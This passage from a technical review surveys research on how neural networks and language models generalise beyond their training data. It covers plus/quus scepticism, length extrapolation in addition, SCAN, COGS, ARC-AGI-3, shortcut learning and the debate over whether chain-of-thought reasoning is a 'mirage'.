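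A point can lie between its neighbours on a curved surface and still be outside their convex hull, just as the midpoint of an arc is not on the straight line between the arc's ends. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, used this observation to answer Balestriero and colleagues. He compressed the 128 numbers in the last hidden layer of small image classifiers to 8, and sometimes 4, with almost no loss of accuracy. In the compressed space, most test images lay inside the hull of the training images. Closeness to the training images predicted correct answers better than being inside the hull did.

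Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, thinks both sides are probably right, in that most predictions are extrapolation relative to the hull and close to interpolation on the manifold. He also recounts an experiment by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who trained a small network on even numbers to repeat the number it was given. The network repeated other nearby even numbers correctly but gave nonsense for odd ones. On the number line, 5 lies between 4 and 6, but if a network reads numbers in binary, every even number ends in 0, so 5, which ends in 1, falls outside the training range. Whether an item counts as interpolation therefore depends on how the model represents it.

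This makes the looser claim hard to test on language models, because nobody has mapped the surface. As a partial check, *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) gave models blends of two word embeddings. In about 20% of cases, simple interpolation between the outputs for the two original embeddings couldn't explain the outputs for the blends. That is evidence against blending along straight lines, but not against blending along a curved surface. A critic who doesn't describe the surface in advance can also explain any result by saying that the items a model got right were on the surface and the others were off it.

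A model can interpolate in this sense and still have learned a rule. If it represents verbs and nouns separately, its representation of "push the cart" may lie among those of its training examples because it has learned how commands are built.

### Plus and quus

The second objection doesn't depend on geometry. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, take it from the philosopher Saul Kripke's 1982 reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein. Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57 and is now asked for 68 + 57. The natural answer is 125. But everything this person has done so far also fits another operation, "quus":

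x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

If the person had been following quus all along, the answer would be 5. More testing doesn't settle which rule they follow. If they add every pair of numbers up to a million correctly, their answers still fit a version of quus that departs from addition at a million and one. Every higher threshold and every wrong answer gives another such rule, so the results of any finite test fit infinitely many rules.

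For example, in *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on strings such as "aabb", in which the two letters are equal in number and every "a" comes before every "b". They then gave it beginnings that break the ordering rule, such as "abaa", and it completed them with equal numbers of each letter 43.7% of the time. The training data has no such strings, so the usual measure of fit does not constrain how a model continues them. Two other models, one given helpful extra training data and the other misleading data, reached the same test loss on ordinary strings but differed widely on strings that broke the ordering rule.

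Barman and colleagues conclude that OOD tests only add to the finite record. They also suspect that many benchmarks labelled OOD are so close to the training distribution that a pass shows only robustness to small shifts. They note that in earlier experiments with numerical tasks, small transformers handled slight shifts but failed abruptly on larger ones. However, they don't measure how far any widely used language benchmark is from a model's training data, so their view of benchmarks remains a suspicion.

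### Addition beyond the trained length

For their main illustration, Barman and colleagues fine-tuned small pretrained models on 50,000 addition problems with numbers of up to n digits, then tested them on longer numbers. Some models received the problems as ordinary text. Others also received numerical features that made the digits or the size of each number explicit. A third method, "Abacus", marked each digit's column. The table shows the percentage of sums that some of the models got entirely correct.

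| Model | n | Method | Up to n digits | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6 | text | 30.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-2 small | 6 | numerical features | 99.5 | 58.3 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 | text | 94.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 | numerical features | 97.7 | 26.7 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 | text | 76.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 | numerical features | 98.5 | 73.4 | 10.4 |
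| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 | Abacus | 91.8 | 72.9 | 34.2 |
| Lucie-7B | 30 | text | 98.6 | 13.6 | 2.3 |
| Lucie-7B | 30 | numerical features | 99.1 | 33.6 | 8.2 |

If tested only on numbers with one or two extra digits, some of these models would have seemed to have largely learned to add, but they mostly failed on numbers two digits longer than that. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that longer numbers test both whether a model can represent them and whether it can apply the procedure. They saw a similar drop when they trained small models to judge whether every number in a sequence was positive. Training on the intermediate steps moved the drop to longer sequences but didn't remove it.

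Kripke's plus/quus argument doesn't predict the collapse in addition, although the collapse has been described that way. The argument doesn't predict failure at any particular length, and it would apply equally to a model that added perfectly at every length tested. The Abacus result suggests a more ordinary explanation. Marking the columns raised accuracy on the longest numbers from zero to 34.2% without teaching the model how to carry, so how a model generalises beyond its training depends heavily on how it is built.

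### Forming a rule and applying it

Barman and colleagues propose testing whether a model can state a rule and then use it. They took 214 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and wrote a matching problem for each with a new setting and new quantities. In one GSM8K problem, Janet gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model has to express the solution as (a − b − c)d. It then applies its own formula to a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 89 and 53, and sells the rest for $17 each, which gives $3,485.

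Two of the models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B, did almost equally well when they solved the new problems directly, getting 91.6% and 90.2% correct. When they had to use their own formula, they scored 86.9% and 72.0%. When the largest quantity in each problem had 13 digits, these scores fell to 43.5% and 30.4%, and Llama-3.1-70B's score fell from 59.3% to 2.3%.

The decline with large numbers is weaker evidence about abstraction than it seems, because long multiplication was evidently the main difficulty. Qwen3-32B had the right formula for 191 of the 214 problems in both conditions, but it reached the right answer for 181 of those 191 with ordinary quantities and only 90 with huge ones. When it received the large-number problems directly, with a list of what each variable stood for, it scored 45.3%, about the same as with its own formula. The researchers had also switched off the Qwen models'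 "thinking" mode and capped the length of answers. The ten models were small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the scores don't show what the best current models can do.

In a simpler test of 190 one-step problems, Qwen3-8B gave the right number for 90.0% and the right formula for 64.7%. Part of the gap arose because the scoring rejected correct formulas written in a different form.

Their most informative results compare the models' answers with the steps they wrote down. In one experiment, the prompt gave a procedure for adding two numbers one column at a time, and the models had to record every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but recorded the steps correctly for only 24 of those. For 55,900 + 40,560, it wrote a string of zeros where the digits of the sum should have been, then gave the correct answer, 96,460. It may well have used another sound method, but it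 did not follow the procedure in the prompt. In another experiment, the models answered 500 yes-or-no geometry questions with the relevant rule supplied. OLMo-2-32B was right 57.4% of the time, not far above chance, and gave a valid derivation in only 17.6% of cases.

### What the argument limits

Barman and colleagues consider several objections. One is that a trained network assigns a probability to every possible continuation, so it has a definite disposition whether or not anyone tests it. They answer that nothing shows this disposition is for plus rather than quus. Another is that a model's built-in biases might steer it to the right rule. They reply that although transformers can in principle carry out any computable procedure, this doesn't show that they learn the right one from examples. A third appeals to learners that revise their hypotheses as data comes in and eventually settle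 on the truth. In their view, this assumes that the terms keep the same meaning as the domain grows, which is what the sceptic disputes.

In Kripke's own solution, 125 is correct because a community of speakers would correct anyone who answered 5. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) builds on this to argue that a machine can match the pattern of addition without following the rule, because rule-following requires taking part in a practice of correction and justification. Barman and colleagues make the related point that speakers in such a practice continually hold each other to the rule, whereas a test only compares a model's answers with a fixed set of past judgments.

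This argument is difficult to use against language models because it was originally about people. As *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) summarises it, no finite record of a person's past applications of a rule determines a unique next one. If that showed that models can't learn addition, it would show the same of every child who has passed an arithmetic exam. The appeal to shared practice explains why 125 is the right answer, but nobody disputes the answer to a benchmark sum. The open question is what process produces it, and Barman and colleagues themselves say that shared practice doesn't settle that. Their argument therefore limits what a test can prove, but it doesn't show that a model has failed to learn.

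Tests can still provide evidence short of proof. Suppose a model initially seems nine times as likely to have learned a particular shortcut as the intended rule. A model with the rule would pass each test 90% of the time, and a model with the shortcut 30% of the time. Each pass then multiplies the odds in favour of the rule by 0.9/0.3 = 3, so three passes take them from 1:9 to 27:9, or three to one. This calculation requires tests that challenge the shortcut in different ways. Three tests that each change the names in a problem give little more evidence than one, because a shortcut that ignores names will pass them all. Changing the names in one test, the length in another and the order of the information in a third is much more informative.

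No series of passes can count against quus in this way if every test stays below its threshold, because quus and plus predict the same answers there. The case against it has to come from what was plausible beforehand. Ord points out that infinitely many functions fit any set of data points, but fewer simple ones do. Quus needs everything that plus needs, along with a threshold and an exception. Freeborn makes a similar idea precise by measuring the length of descriptions. A hypothesis H compresses the data D if

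L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

where L(H) is the length of the hypothesis, L(D | H) is the length of whatever it leaves unexplained, and L(D) is the length of the data listed in full. Freeborn adds that compression is not enough, because shortcuts also compress the training data. A preference for simplicity makes quus unlikely, but it can make a shortcut more likely, and neural networks often do settle on shortcuts when their training data allows it.

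*Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) offers a way to express how much these prior constraints matter. It defines "extrapolation uncertainty" as the worst that any model of a given class could do on a sequence at most a distance δ from the training data, if the model fits that data perfectly. This uncertainty is zero when δ is zero and generally grows with δ. It also depends on the class. Two data points determine every other value if only straight lines are allowed, but no amount of data determines the value at an unseen point if any function is allowed. Kripke's sceptic allows any function, whereas real training methods produce some functions far more readily than others.

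### Local, broad and extreme generalisation

Even a model that has learned a rule may have learned only a narrow one. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) distinguishes three levels of generalisation. Local generalisation means handling new examples from a known distribution, for one or more tasks that the training data covers densely. Broad generalisation means handling a whole category of related tasks, including situations the system's creators did not foresee, such as making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Extreme generalisation means handling new tasks that share only abstract features with anything encountered before.

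Most near-OOD tests fall just beyond the local level. "Push the cart" is outside the training distribution, but the task is the same, and the researcher chose in advance what to change. Chollet would call such a change a known unknown. A test is closer to the broad level when it includes changes that nobody prepared the model for.

What a pass proves depends on the developers as well as the training data. Chollet distinguishes situations new to the system from those new to both the system and its developers. If a team knows that a test will use longer sums, it can add column markers, and a pass then partly reflects the team's insight. For the same reason, he argues that a benchmark with many published tasks still measures skill at those tasks. A near-OOD test can therefore become less demanding after publication even if its items stay the same, especially if near-copies of them enter later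 training data.

Chollet wrote in 2019 that only humans, and possibly other intelligent species, showed extreme generalisation. In the abstract of a 2025 talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, he still held that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization". He and his colleagues then built ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player has to work out without instructions. Chollet (2026) reported that humans could solve all the games, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March.

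By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between moves, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the second set-up, the model at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. These results make out of date the view in Chollet's textbook that language models are helpless when a problem has no direct equivalent in their training data. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, still declines to call the model generally intelligent, because the games are deterministic and have fixed goals. So even when a test is far from the training data, passing it does not prove that a model has the ability the test is meant to measure.

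### Failures and passes

A single wrong answer disproves the claim that a model always applies a rule correctly, a claim that no number of right answers could prove. But it doesn't necessarily show that the model hasn't learned the rule. People who know how to add still make mistakes with 35-digit numbers. In another of Barman and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B got 99.6% of individual calculations right. On problems that combined up to five operations, it scored only 27.5% when it had to answer immediately, but 97.2% when it could write out the intermediate results. Someone who saw only the 27.5% might have concluded that the model couldn't combine the operations.

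A failure is most informative when the model can do each part of the task separately, has enough space to work through it, and makes the error that a specific shortcut would produce. If a model pulls the cart when told to push it, and pushes the box when told to pull it, it is probably choosing the action based on the noun rather than the verb.

A pass rules out only the explanations that predicted a failure, but it can also support a statistical claim about similar items. If a model makes no errors on 300 randomly chosen new pairs of verb and noun, its error rate on pairs of that kind is below 1% with 95% confidence. That figure doesn't extend to longer commands or different sentence structures, and it doesn't show how the model found the answers. A model that ignored the noun and used only the verb would also push the cart correctly. Detecting this would require commands in which the noun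 changes the movement, such as "push the button", which takes one finger instead of two hands.

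## Models trained from scratch with parts of the data held out

When a pretrained model gets a test item right, that item may have been in its training data. Researchers can rule this out by generating a dataset, holding out one kind of item and training a new model on the rest. Because they know everything in the training data, they can say exactly how a test item differs from it. They can also change one property of the training data while keeping the test the same, and repeat the training from different random starting points to measure how much of a result is due to chance. However, the data is artificial, and the models are usually thousands of times smaller than the ones people use.

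### SCAN and COGS

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested whether a network that learns a new verb can use it in familiar constructions. Their dataset, SCAN, contains all 20,910 commands that a small grammar can build from 13 words, each paired with a sequence of actions. For example, "jump left" means turning left and then jumping. They trained recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time and were the standard language models before transformers. When they split the commands at random, the best network got 99.8% of the test commands right.

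In their best-known split, the training data contained "jump" only as a command by itself, alongside all the commands built from "walk", "run" and "look". The best network got 1.2% of the remaining "jump" commands, such as "jump twice", right. When the researchers did the same with "turn left", the best network got 90.3%. In training, these networks had seen the command "turn left" only by itself, but they had produced the action of turning left many times, because commands such as "walk left" require it. They had produced the action of jumping only in response to "jump" by itself.

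Even the successful networks didn't behave as if they had learned a rule. One network could follow "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left".

Accuracy rose as more of the longer "jump" commands were added to the training data. With 8 of them, accuracy on the rest was 38.3%, with 16 it was 77.8%, and with 32 it was 88.4%. Lake and Baroni took this gradual improvement as a sign that the networks had not learned a general rule, since a learner that had would need only one example. But they conceded that the training data in the original split might have given too little indication that jumping was the same sort of action as walking. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) replied that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation.

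Researchers later improved on the original scores by changing either the network or the data. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reported that a network that separates syntax from semantics did substantially better than other recurrent networks. Moisio and colleagues added invented verbs to the data.

*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) used sentences closer to ordinary English. Models had to translate each sentence into a logical formula that states who did what to whom. For example, the word "hedgehog" appeared in the training sentences only as a subject ("A hedgehog ate the cake"), and the test used it as an object ("The baby liked the hedgehog"). The test covered 21 such differences from the training sentences. Small transformers and recurrent networks scored 96% to 99% on ordinary test sentences, but averaged only 16% to 35% on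 sentences with these differences. Scores also varied a lot between networks that differed only in their random starting point, with a standard deviation of 6 to 8 percentage points.

Some gaps were harder than others. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) distinguishes lexical gaps like the hedgehog one, where a model has to put a word into a familiar sentence pattern, from structural gaps, where the pattern is new. In one structural gap, phrases like "the cake on the plate" appeared only as objects in training and as subjects in the test. *ReCOGS* (2023) reported that almost no models of the time had made progress on this gap, but traced much of the difficulty to incidental details of the formulas. COGS formulas identify each thing by the position of its word in the sentence, so the cake in "A hedgehog ate the cake" is x₄. A model could interpret a sentence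 correctly and still be marked wrong for writing the wrong number.

Both datasets have been public for years, so a high score from a model pretrained on web text would no longer show that the model can generalise to held-out data. The same problem applies to Codex's results on CFQ.

### New pairings of familiar parts

Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, studied whether a model that learns a fact in one kind of sentence can recall it in another. Their "facts" are 100 arbitrary pairs of tokens, and their "templates" are 10 artificial styles of text. Each template generates sequences from three generic tokens, with fixed probabilities for which token follows which, and reserves two positions for the two halves of a fact. The researchers trained small transformers on each fact in one to nine of the templates, then gave them the first half of a sequence that placed the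 fact in a template it had not appeared in during training. To finish the sequence correctly, a model had to continue in the template's style and put the second half of the fact in the right position.

The models eventually reached perfect scores on familiar pairings of fact and template. On new pairings, they often failed if each fact had appeared in only one or two templates. When the templates differed in where they placed the fact, models learned the right positions slowly or not at all. When the templates differed in their probabilities, the models' predictions for the generic tokens got worse with prolonged training. In some versions, models trained with very little diversity could not recall the facts in new templates however long they were trained.

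Facts that appeared in many templates also took longer to learn, so an intermediate level of diversity worked best when training time was short.

Behnia and colleagues then took the input and output layers from a model trained on diverse data and retrained the remaining layers on the low-diversity data. The model could now learn a solution that generalised, though for factual recall both layers had to be replaced. The network could therefore represent a general solution, but ordinary training on the narrow data did not find it.

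A harder test reverses pairings that the model has learned to rely on. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) gave transformers a three-item example followed by two items to complete. The items were arbitrary tokens, but the task can be illustrated with words. If the example is "dog cat dog", the pattern is ABA, so "pen" should follow "pen cup". If it is "dog cat cat", the pattern is ABB and the answer is "cup". In the fully biased version of the training data, half the vocabulary appeared only in role A and the other half only in role B. At test time, they swapped the roles.

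Fully biased data allows a shortcut. If "dog" is always an A word and "cat" always a B word, a model can get every training item right using only the third word of the example, answering with the first word of the query after "dog" and the second after "cat". On the test example "cat dog cat", this shortcut gives the second word of the query, but the pattern is ABA, so the first is correct.

With a vocabulary of 100 tokens and two rules, models trained on fully biased data failed the reversed test, while models trained without bias did well. With larger vocabularies, models succeeded at every level of bias. An in-distribution test would not have shown this difference, because accuracy on it was near its ceiling at every level.

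Li and Webb also checked whether the models represented the two roles internally. They replaced a model's average internal activity for one role with that for the other, and measured how often its answer switched to the one the opposite rule would give. In models that had just reached 95% accuracy, the answer switched 5% of the time with 100 tokens and almost always with 500 or more. Training on ten rules instead of two raised the figure for 100 tokens to 95%. Much longer training also raised it sharply, so a model may start with a shortcut and develop a more general solution after its accuracy has stopped improving.

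### When a lookup table is the simplest rule

Vocabulary size might matter because of the way learning favours simple rules. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, analyse an idealised learner that considers every rule consistent with its training data and chooses the one with the shortest description. Within the training distribution, this is a sound policy. If the chosen rule f takes |f| bits to describe and fits n independent training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error rate on new examples from the same distribution is at most

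(|f| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

For a 100-bit rule and 10,000 examples, this gives an error rate below 0.8% with 95% confidence. The guarantee does not apply to examples from a different distribution.

In one of their illustrations, the task is to accept only strings made of some zeros followed by the same number of ones. The training set contains every string of up to four digits, of which only 01 and 0011 qualify. A lookup table that accepts those two strings and rejects everything else fits the training data perfectly. It can also be shorter than a procedure that checks the order of the digits and compares the two counts, in which case the learner will choose it and wrongly reject 000111.

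If the training set covered strings of up to 40 digits, the table would need 20 entries, some of them long, while the general procedure would stay the same length. The same reasoning applies to the reversed roles. Memorising a fixed role for each token takes about one bit per token, so roughly 100 bits for 100 tokens and 10,000 bits for 10,000, while the rule "complete the pattern in the example" doesn't get longer as the vocabulary grows. On this account, diverse data helps by making shortcuts longer to describe than the intended rule.

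Real networks don't search through rules in order of length, and nobody can directly determine how many bits a transformer needs to encode a given rule. The account is therefore more useful for explaining results than for predicting how much diversity a task will need.

### Greater length and depth

Yang and colleagues tested their account on nested arithmetic in which only the last digit counts. To evaluate add(square(double(2)), 1), a model doubles 2 to get 4, squares it to get 6 (the last digit of 16), and adds 1 to get 7. They trained two versions of the same six-layer transformer. The first wrote out intermediate steps before answering (chain-of-thought reasoning) and could see everything it had written. The second opened a separate context for each subproblem and passed only the answer back.

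Both versions trained on computations of up to 595 tokens. The table shows the percentage of final answers they got right on new problems, grouped by length relative to that limit.

| Length of computation | Sees everything | Separate contexts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1 times the limit | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| 1–1.25 | 79.0 | 99.3 |
| 1.25–1.5 | 24.5 | 99.3 |
| 1.5–2 | 14.2 | 99.6 |
| 2–2.5 | 10.6 | 98.6 |
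| 2.5–3 | 6.2 | 95.7 |
| 3–5 | 10.1 | 92.4 |
| more than 5 | 9.7 | 76.4 |

A score near 10% is about chance, since there are ten possible digits. When the training data instead nested computations to a depth of at most 10, both versions were again nearly perfect below that limit. Above it, the version that saw everything became steadily less accurate with depth, while the other stayed accurate.

Yang and colleagues also planted shortcuts in the training data, because the length results alone don't show that the first version had learned one. In one experiment, a value from deep inside the computation always matched the final answer in training. The model that had access to this value scored 100% on ordinary test items. When the match was broken, it scored 7.0% and gave the planted value as its answer in 92.7% of cases. Across six such experiments, the version that had access to everything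 scored between 0.3% and 14.7% once the shortcut was broken, and the version with separate contexts scored between 86.0% and 99.7%.

The second version had an advantage because its designers knew which parts of the computation were irrelevant to each step and hid them. A long problem was out of distribution as a whole, but the model saw only one subproblem at a time, and most of these were like those in training. Its accuracy fell only on the longest computations, where some subproblems took up more text than any in training.

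Recurrent networks had shown a similar drop on SCAN. Lake and Baroni trained them on commands that required up to 22 actions and tested them on commands that required 24 to 48. The best network got 20.8% right. When they prevented it from stopping before it had produced the right number of actions, it got 60.2% right, so a good part of the failure came from stopping too early.

### Greater distance and larger grids

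A text longer than those seen in training has positions that are new to the model, and its related tokens may also be further apart. Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, separated these two changes by fixing the input length at 256 tokens. They trained transformers to copy ten tokens after a delay. In the main experiment, they used delays of 15 to 25 tokens in training and tested on shorter and longer ones.

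All the models were accurate at the trained delays. Outside that range, accuracy depended heavily on positional encoding, which marks each token's place in the text. Models with RoPE, the encoding most widely used in large language models, generalised worst. Those with no explicit encoding did best, apparently because a transformer that sees only earlier tokens can learn to infer their relative positions.

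In another experiment, Nevermann and Gros trained on delays from 0 up to a maximum of between 5 and 50 tokens. Training on more delays improved accuracy on unseen ones, but with diminishing returns. They measured this with the ratio

P = (total accuracy over untrained delays) / (total accuracy over trained delays)

and found that P fell as the range of training delays grew. For example, a model that trains on 10 delays and handles 8 new ones has a ratio of 0.8. If training on 50 delays lets it handle 20 new ones, it generalises further in absolute terms, but its ratio is only 0.4.

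When the models also learned a second task, copying only the even numbers at delays just beyond those of the first task, most models with RoPE did worse on new delays. The others often did better at moderate distances and worse at large ones.

*A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026) varied the size of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer how the first grid in each pair was transformed and apply the same transformation to a new grid. A program for each type of puzzle can generate many versions with the same kind of transformation. Small grids were at most 15 × 15 and large ones more than 16 × 16. Unlike the other studies here, this one fine-tuned small pretrained models, so the researchers controlled the fine-tuning data but not the pretraining data. The table shows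 the percentage of grids the models got completely right.

| Model | Small test grids, trained on small | Small test grids, trained on large | Large test grids, trained on large | Large test grids, trained on small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.5 | 51.4 | 65.0 | 24.3 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 53.1 | 36.4 | 42.4 | 12.7 |
| T5Gemma | 64.4 | 45.0 | 33.9 | 5.9 |

Training on large grids and testing on small ones worked much better than the reverse, partly because large grids are harder for most of these models regardless of training. Comparing models on the same test grids is fairer. On small test grids, training on large grids instead of small ones lowered scores by 17 to 19 points. On large test grids, training on small grids instead of large ones lowered them by 28 to 41 points. The asymmetry is smaller by this measure but still clear. Nishat and colleagues suggest that text length is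 partly responsible, since a model reads a grid cell by cell and a 20 × 20 grid has four times as many cells as a 10 × 10 one.

They also increased the number of puzzle types in the training data from 60 to 193, while testing on the same 50 types. Accuracy rose from 39.3% to 51.6% for Qwen3, from 39.1% to 45.0% for Qwen1.5-MoE and from 7.5% to 13.0% for T5Gemma, with the gains concentrated in some of the types. Each type contributed 50 examples, so the training data also more than tripled in size, and the gains can't be attributed to variety alone.

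### The dispute over chain-of-thought reasoning

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, draw the most sweeping conclusion from this kind of experiment. They trained models on two operations on strings of letters. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The models learned to apply two operations in a row and to write out the intermediate string.

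On familiar combinations, every response was correct. When training included three of the four combinations and the test used the fourth, which moves the first letter to the end twice, 0.01% of responses were correct. The models wrote the intermediate string correctly every time and then almost always gave the wrong answer. In another experiment, models were trained on the two different operations in one order and tested on them in the other. They always gave the right answer but never the right intermediate string. The two operations give the same result in either order, so this is an instance of the equivalence that Pruthi and colleagues warn about.

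Changes in length and format also caused failures. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or remove letters to make four. Inserting, deleting or replacing a token in the question also reduced accuracy, and insertions reduced it most. Zhao and colleagues conclude that apparent reasoning can be a "mirage" produced by memorised or interpolated patterns.

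They support this conclusion with a theorem. If the loss on any example is at most B, then with probability at least 1 − δ

R_test ≤ R_train + 2BΔ + B √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where R_train is the average loss on n training examples, R_test is the expected loss on the test distribution, and Δ measures how far the two distributions differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The theorem gives a ceiling on the loss, so it can't show that the loss will be high. It is also uninformative for held-out combinations. None of them occurs in training, so Δ is 1 and the ceiling is at least 2B, when the loss could never exceed B anyway. The case for a mirage therefore depends on the experiments.

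In a blog post replying to the study, *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke makes three objections. The first is that applying fixed operations is computation, whereas reasoning involves choosing between approaches and changing course when one fails. The second is that a model with about 600,000 parameters is too small to support conclusions about large ones. The third is that people also rely on templates and do badly outside their own field, so the study needed a human comparison.

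The objection about size is now somewhat weaker, because in a fuller version of the study similar patterns of failure appeared in models trained from scratch with up to 3 billion parameters and in fine-tuned versions of LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The first objection limits what the study shows about reasoning in general, but applying two known operations in a new combination is still a fair near-OOD test. A human comparison would be hard to interpret, because people have years of experience with letters and instructions, while a model trained from scratch has only its training set.

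That training set had only two operations and three combinations. We would expect failure here under the simplicity account, since memorising three procedures may well be easier than learning how operations combine in general. The models quickly learned the unseen combination when fine-tuned on a mixture in which it made up only about 0.015% of the data. Zhao and colleagues see this as more evidence that models depend on familiar patterns, but as with "jump", the models may have had most of what they needed and lacked a hint about how to use it.

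Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, reach a more optimistic result. They consider a model that has learned each step of a task separately but has never seen the whole task, and prove that its expected loss on a task of T steps satisfies

R_task ≤ (Bk / ln 2) · (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T)

where Rᵢ is the expected loss on step i by itself, k is the number of tokens per step and B is again the largest possible loss. If every step has the same small loss, a 20-step task has a ceiling twice as high as a 10-step one, so the guarantee weakens gradually with length. In their experiments, on artificial sequence operations and on GSM8K, models trained to write out steps generalised from short or restricted chains to longer and unseen combinations. On the artificial task, models trained without the steps failed to pick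 up how the operations combine.

The two studies can both be right. The guarantee assumes that each step, as the model encounters it, is in distribution, and Liang and colleagues found it crucial that the model write down the current state. If the training steps differ from the ones the test requires, their bound has an extra term for the difference. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the model reads an unfamiliar pair of instructions at every step, so even a familiar step appears in a new context. Yang and colleagues remove this kind of novelty by using separate contexts.

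*On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) argues that transformers cannot learn some rules, even with written steps, so a model can match such a rule only over a finite range. More varied training data extends the range but doesn't remove the limit, which the paper summarises as "a bigger mirage is still a mirage". Like the argument about plus and quus, this one doesn't establish where the range ends, and it implies that no finite benchmark could distinguish a model that has learned the rule from one that matches it only over a finite range. In practice, how far more data extends the range matters more than whether the range is infinite.

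### From small models to large ones

Diverse training data helped in most of these experiments, but only some kinds of diversity help with a given test. More examples of "walk" would not have given the SCAN networks any information about "jump". Zhao and colleagues found that raising the share of one-step problems in a fixed-size training set improved accuracy on one-step problems but reduced it on two-step ones. Success on one kind of shift is also a poor predictor of success on another. The best networks on SCAN scored 99.8% when the commands left out of training were chosen at random, 20.8% when they were longer than the training commands, and 1.2% when they were built around "jump".

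It is harder to say what these results mean for large models. If a small network fails, its training set was not enough for that kind of network to learn the rule. A large pretrained model has also been trained on countless sentences in which "jump" behaves like other verbs, so it hardly has the gap that made the SCAN networks fail. The failures of LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B on letter strings show that pretraining doesn't remove every gap, but both had been fine-tuned on the same narrow data, which may have taught them to treat the task narrowly.

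Success in a small model shows that a network of this type can learn the rule from suitable data, but a larger model may solve the same problem differently. Li and Webb could check this because earlier work had identified the components that large pretrained models use for similar patterns. Their small transformers developed one of the same components, which recognises the role a token plays whatever the token is, but they used a different mechanism from the large models to apply the rule to new words.

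## Fine-tuned models tested at increasing distance from their training examples

Researchers who fine-tune a pretrained model know every example they added, so they can measure how far the effect of those examples reaches. Most such studies report one score on familiar data and one on unfamiliar data. In *The Generalization Spectrum*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) instead built a series of test problems for each training problem, each sharing less structure with it than the one before, and measured transfer distance by how much structure was no longer shared.

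### One problem at five distances

The 64 training problems, or seeds, come from Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests. To solve one, a model has to write a program that passes every test case. Zhang and colleagues used a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, and chose problems that were difficult for it but that it solved at least once in eight attempts.

In one seed, a girl has to cross a maze with two rows of cells, from the top left corner to the bottom right. Cells turn to lava or back to solid ground one at a time, and after each change the program has to report whether she can get out. The maze can have 100,000 columns and there can be as many changes, so searching the whole maze after each one would take too long. But lava blocks her way only when a lava cell in one row touches a lava cell in the other, along a side or at a corner, so a fast program can keep a count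 of such pairs and update it after each change.

The table shows this seed at each of the five levels. The last column gives the average cosine similarity between the wording of the test problems and their seeds, across all 64.

| Level | Example | What it still shares with the seed | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same problem | the maze, solved in Python | everything | – |
| New language | the maze, solved in C++ | story, task, algorithm family | 1.00 |
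| New story | a trolley on two railway lines whose segments close and reopen | task, algorithm family | 0.51 |
| Same family | the fewest buses needed to travel between two cities | algorithm family | 0.37 |
| Unrelated | whether a tree with one added edge has a path of exactly k edges | nothing by design | 0.35 |

GPT-5.2 wrote the new stories. To check them, Gemini 3 Pro solved each rewritten problem without seeing the original, and its program had to pass the original tests. A program that solves the maze therefore also solves the railway problem without changes.

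Text similarity and shared structure do not match in two places. The railway problem is the same task as the maze, but its similarity score is closer to those of the unrelated problems than to the maze's. The last two levels have almost the same similarity, although only one has to share the seed's algorithm family. These families are as broad as graph theory or data structures. In this example, the "unrelated" problem is also about paths through a network, so it arguably has as much in common with the maze as the bus problem does.

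The far problems are also harder. The seed problems have an average difficulty rating of 1706, compared with 1905 for far problems in the same family and 2076 for unrelated ones. A lower pass rate on more distant problems therefore doesn't by itself show that learning failed to transfer. A better test of transfer is to compare the trained and untrained models on the same problems.

### Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and examples in the prompt

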